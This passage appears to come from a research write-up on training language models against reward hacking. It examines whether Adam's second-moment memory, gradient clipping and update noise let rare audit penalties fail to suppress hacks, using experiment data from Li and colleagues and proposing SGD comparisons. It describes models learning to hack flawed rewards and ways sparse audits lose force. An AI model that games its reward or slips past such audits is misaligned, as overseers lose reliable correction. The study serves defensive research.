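Whether Adam can reverse an audit signal depends on how many audits fall within one memory length of v. Only audits that change a reward affect the gradient as the running example assumes, so the table also includes counts of fines and caught hacks. These counts change as the model learns, so the table gives them for the start of training.

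| Runs | Responses per update | Audits per update | Fines or caught hacks per update | Memory length | Updates in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, p = 2% | 512 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 600 |
| *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, p = 20% | 512 | 102 | 10 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Li and colleagues, number task, inverse-probability weighting | 128 | 16 | 9 | 1,000 | 80 |
| Li and colleagues, programming, weighted groups | 256 | 36 | 20 | 100 | 40 |

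The memory length in the first two rows is an assumption, because the paper doesn't list β2 among its training settings. Its runs used the open-source library verl, whose settings guide, *训练配置参数与指标说明*, lists AdamW defaults of β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and a gradient norm limit of 1.0.

The first two rows also assume one update per step. According to verl's *Config Explanation*, the library can split each batch into smaller ones and make an update with each. With four updates per step, p = 2% would give an average of about 0.25 fines per update, but still about 250 fines per memory length.

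Audits are common in all of these runs. With 512 responses per step and p = 2%, only about one step in 31,000 has no audit. Fines are less common. At first, only about 10% of responses exceed the tolerance, so about 36% of steps have no fine.

In one version of the running example, the flawed reward contributes −1 to the gradient, 0.2% of responses receive a fine, and the fines contribute +2 on average. With 512 responses per step, the gradient is −1 if there is no fine, about +0.95 with one and about +2.9 with two. Since 64% of steps contain a fine, even sign descent lowers θ on average, and so does Adam.

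The actual fines were less favorable than this because they only just outweighed the flawed reward. Above the tolerance, the average correction exceeds the flawed reward by a fraction δ of about 0.02 at p = 2%. The earlier break-even condition then requires about 25 fines per memory length. β2 = 0.999 would give about 1,000, but β2 = 0.95 would give only about 20, and Adam could then push the excess slightly the wrong way. The effect would be small because the objective is so flat there.

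The runs by Li and colleagues were shorter than v's averaging window, so v had little time to decay. After 80 updates with β2 = 0.999, the first squared gradient still has 92% of its original weight. In the programming runs, which started with a fresh optimizer, the first squared gradient still has 68% of its weight after 40 updates with β2 = 0.99. So v can't have fallen far enough between audits for Adam to reverse the audits' signal.

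The results are also evidence against a reversal. Hacking fell under inverse-probability weighting, including on the programming problems when the program audited only 10% of groups and multiplied the corrections by 10. Li and colleagues also used the starting model to predict whether each run would suppress hacking. They added up the advantages that hacks would receive under the audit scheme and used only the sign of the total. This method ignores the optimizer, but it was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 they had predicted in advance. If AdamW had often reversed the signal, the predictions would have failed more often.

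The size of the total didn't predict which schemes would work best. One scheme had a more negative total than the low-pass rule throughout training but ended with 47.81% hacks, compared with 31.25% for the low-pass rule. The optimizer could be part of the reason, since Adam may affect how fast a model changes even if it doesn't affect the direction.

### Shorter steps

Gradient noise increases v, which shortens Adam's steps. In the 512-response version of the running example, the average gradient is +1 at both audit probabilities, but the mean squared gradient is about 4.9 at p = 2% and 1.4 at p = 20%. With a long memory, Adam lowers θ by 0.45α per step at p = 2% and by 0.85α at p = 20%. Rare, severe fines would therefore correct the model about half as fast as frequent, smaller ones. In a real model, other noise in the gradient would make the difference smaller.

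The actual runs show little sign of this. The trusted scores and the shares in the earlier table imply that the flawed score rose by about 1.6 standard deviations at both p = 2% and p = 20%. If much shorter steps had held back the runs with rare fines, their flawed score should have risen less. The check is fairly crude, because 600 steps may have been enough for the slower runs to catch up.

Shorter steps are a more plausible problem in the number task, where training ended after 80 updates. In a group of eight responses with two hacks, three correct answers and three failures, the squared advantages add up to 4.9 under a full audit and to 22.9 on average under inverse-probability weighting with p = 0.28. If sampling noise dominates the gradient, the weighting makes the gradient's typical size about 2.2 times as large and Adam's average step less than half as long.

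Most of the hacks disappeared early, but their squared gradients stayed in v. If hacking had continued at its initial rate for a quarter of the run and then stopped, which would roughly match the average hack rate in one run, steps at the end would still be about 28% shorter than under a full audit. The model would have learned less about the task in the same number of updates. That could explain some of the lost accuracy, but it doesn't explain why more answers hit the length limit.

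One programming run is weak evidence that v can hold back later changes. With a penalty of −11.5 and audits of 10% of passing responses, hacks fell to 2.0% of responses around steps 16 to 20, then rose to 10.2% by steps 36 to 40. Li and colleagues continued the run with a fresh optimizer, and hacks reached 44.9% within ten steps. Resetting v removes the squared gradients from the early penalties, so Adam can take longer steps toward the hack. But hacking was already rising, and they had no matching run that kept the old optimizer state, so the reset may have made little difference.

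### Clipped gradients

Gradient clipping could also have weakened the audits. Li and colleagues clipped the gradient norm to 1.0. This is the library's default, so the runs with fines probably used it too.

In the example with 512 responses, a clipping limit of 1 would reduce the average gradient from +1 to +0.27 when p = 2%, because most of the correction comes from steps with two or more fines. When p = 20%, the average would fall only to +0.75. Clipping therefore weakens rare, severe fines far more than frequent, mild ones, which matches the pattern in the win rates.

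In a real model, the clipping limit applies to the norm of the whole gradient, so its effect also depends on the other parameters. If ordinary gradients are far below the limit and those from large penalties are far above it, clipping removes much of the audit signal. If every gradient exceeds the limit by about the same factor, clipping has almost no effect, because Adam cancels a common factor. Logging the gradient norm before clipping, on steps with and without large penalties, would show which case is closer.

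### Separating Adam from ordinary noise

Noisy audits could reduce accuracy even with SGD. A single large step can make good answers less likely, and the model then generates its next responses with the changed parameters, so later audits may not reverse the change.

Li and colleagues measured one source of this noise before it reached the optimizer. They froze a model and used an audit rule that checks only part of each group. They shuffled the advantages among the hacks in each group and computed how far the gradient pointed toward more hacking. Shuffling changed this quantity by 0.0024 (root mean square), while its mean was only −0.0011. In a single update, the choice of which similar hack to penalize can therefore matter more than the average effect of the audits. Auditing whole groups eliminates this noise. Inverse-probability weighting of single responses should have the same problem,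 though they didn't measure it in that case.

They also computed the first step a fresh Adam optimizer would take, but the results were too noisy to compare. They concluded that the test doesn't identify the optimizer's contribution.

None of the three groups varied the optimizer, β2 or the clipping limit. Repeating the full audit and weighted random groups with SGD and no clipping would test whether these settings contribute to the gap of about 8 to 12 points. This is practical because Mukherjee and colleagues found that SGD matches AdamW in ordinary reinforcement learning of language models. If the gap remained, Adam could not be its main cause. If it shrank, repeating the runs with AdamW but no clipping would show how much of the change came from the optimizer and how much from clipping.

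Testing Adam's reversal would require much rarer audits. The programming runs started with about 62 hacks per update and had a memory of 100 updates. To catch only one hack per memory length, the program would have to audit about 0.016% of passing responses, roughly one two-thousandth of the share that Li and colleagues audited. A run would also have to last much longer than 40 updates, because a 40-update run would probably end before an audit caught a hack.
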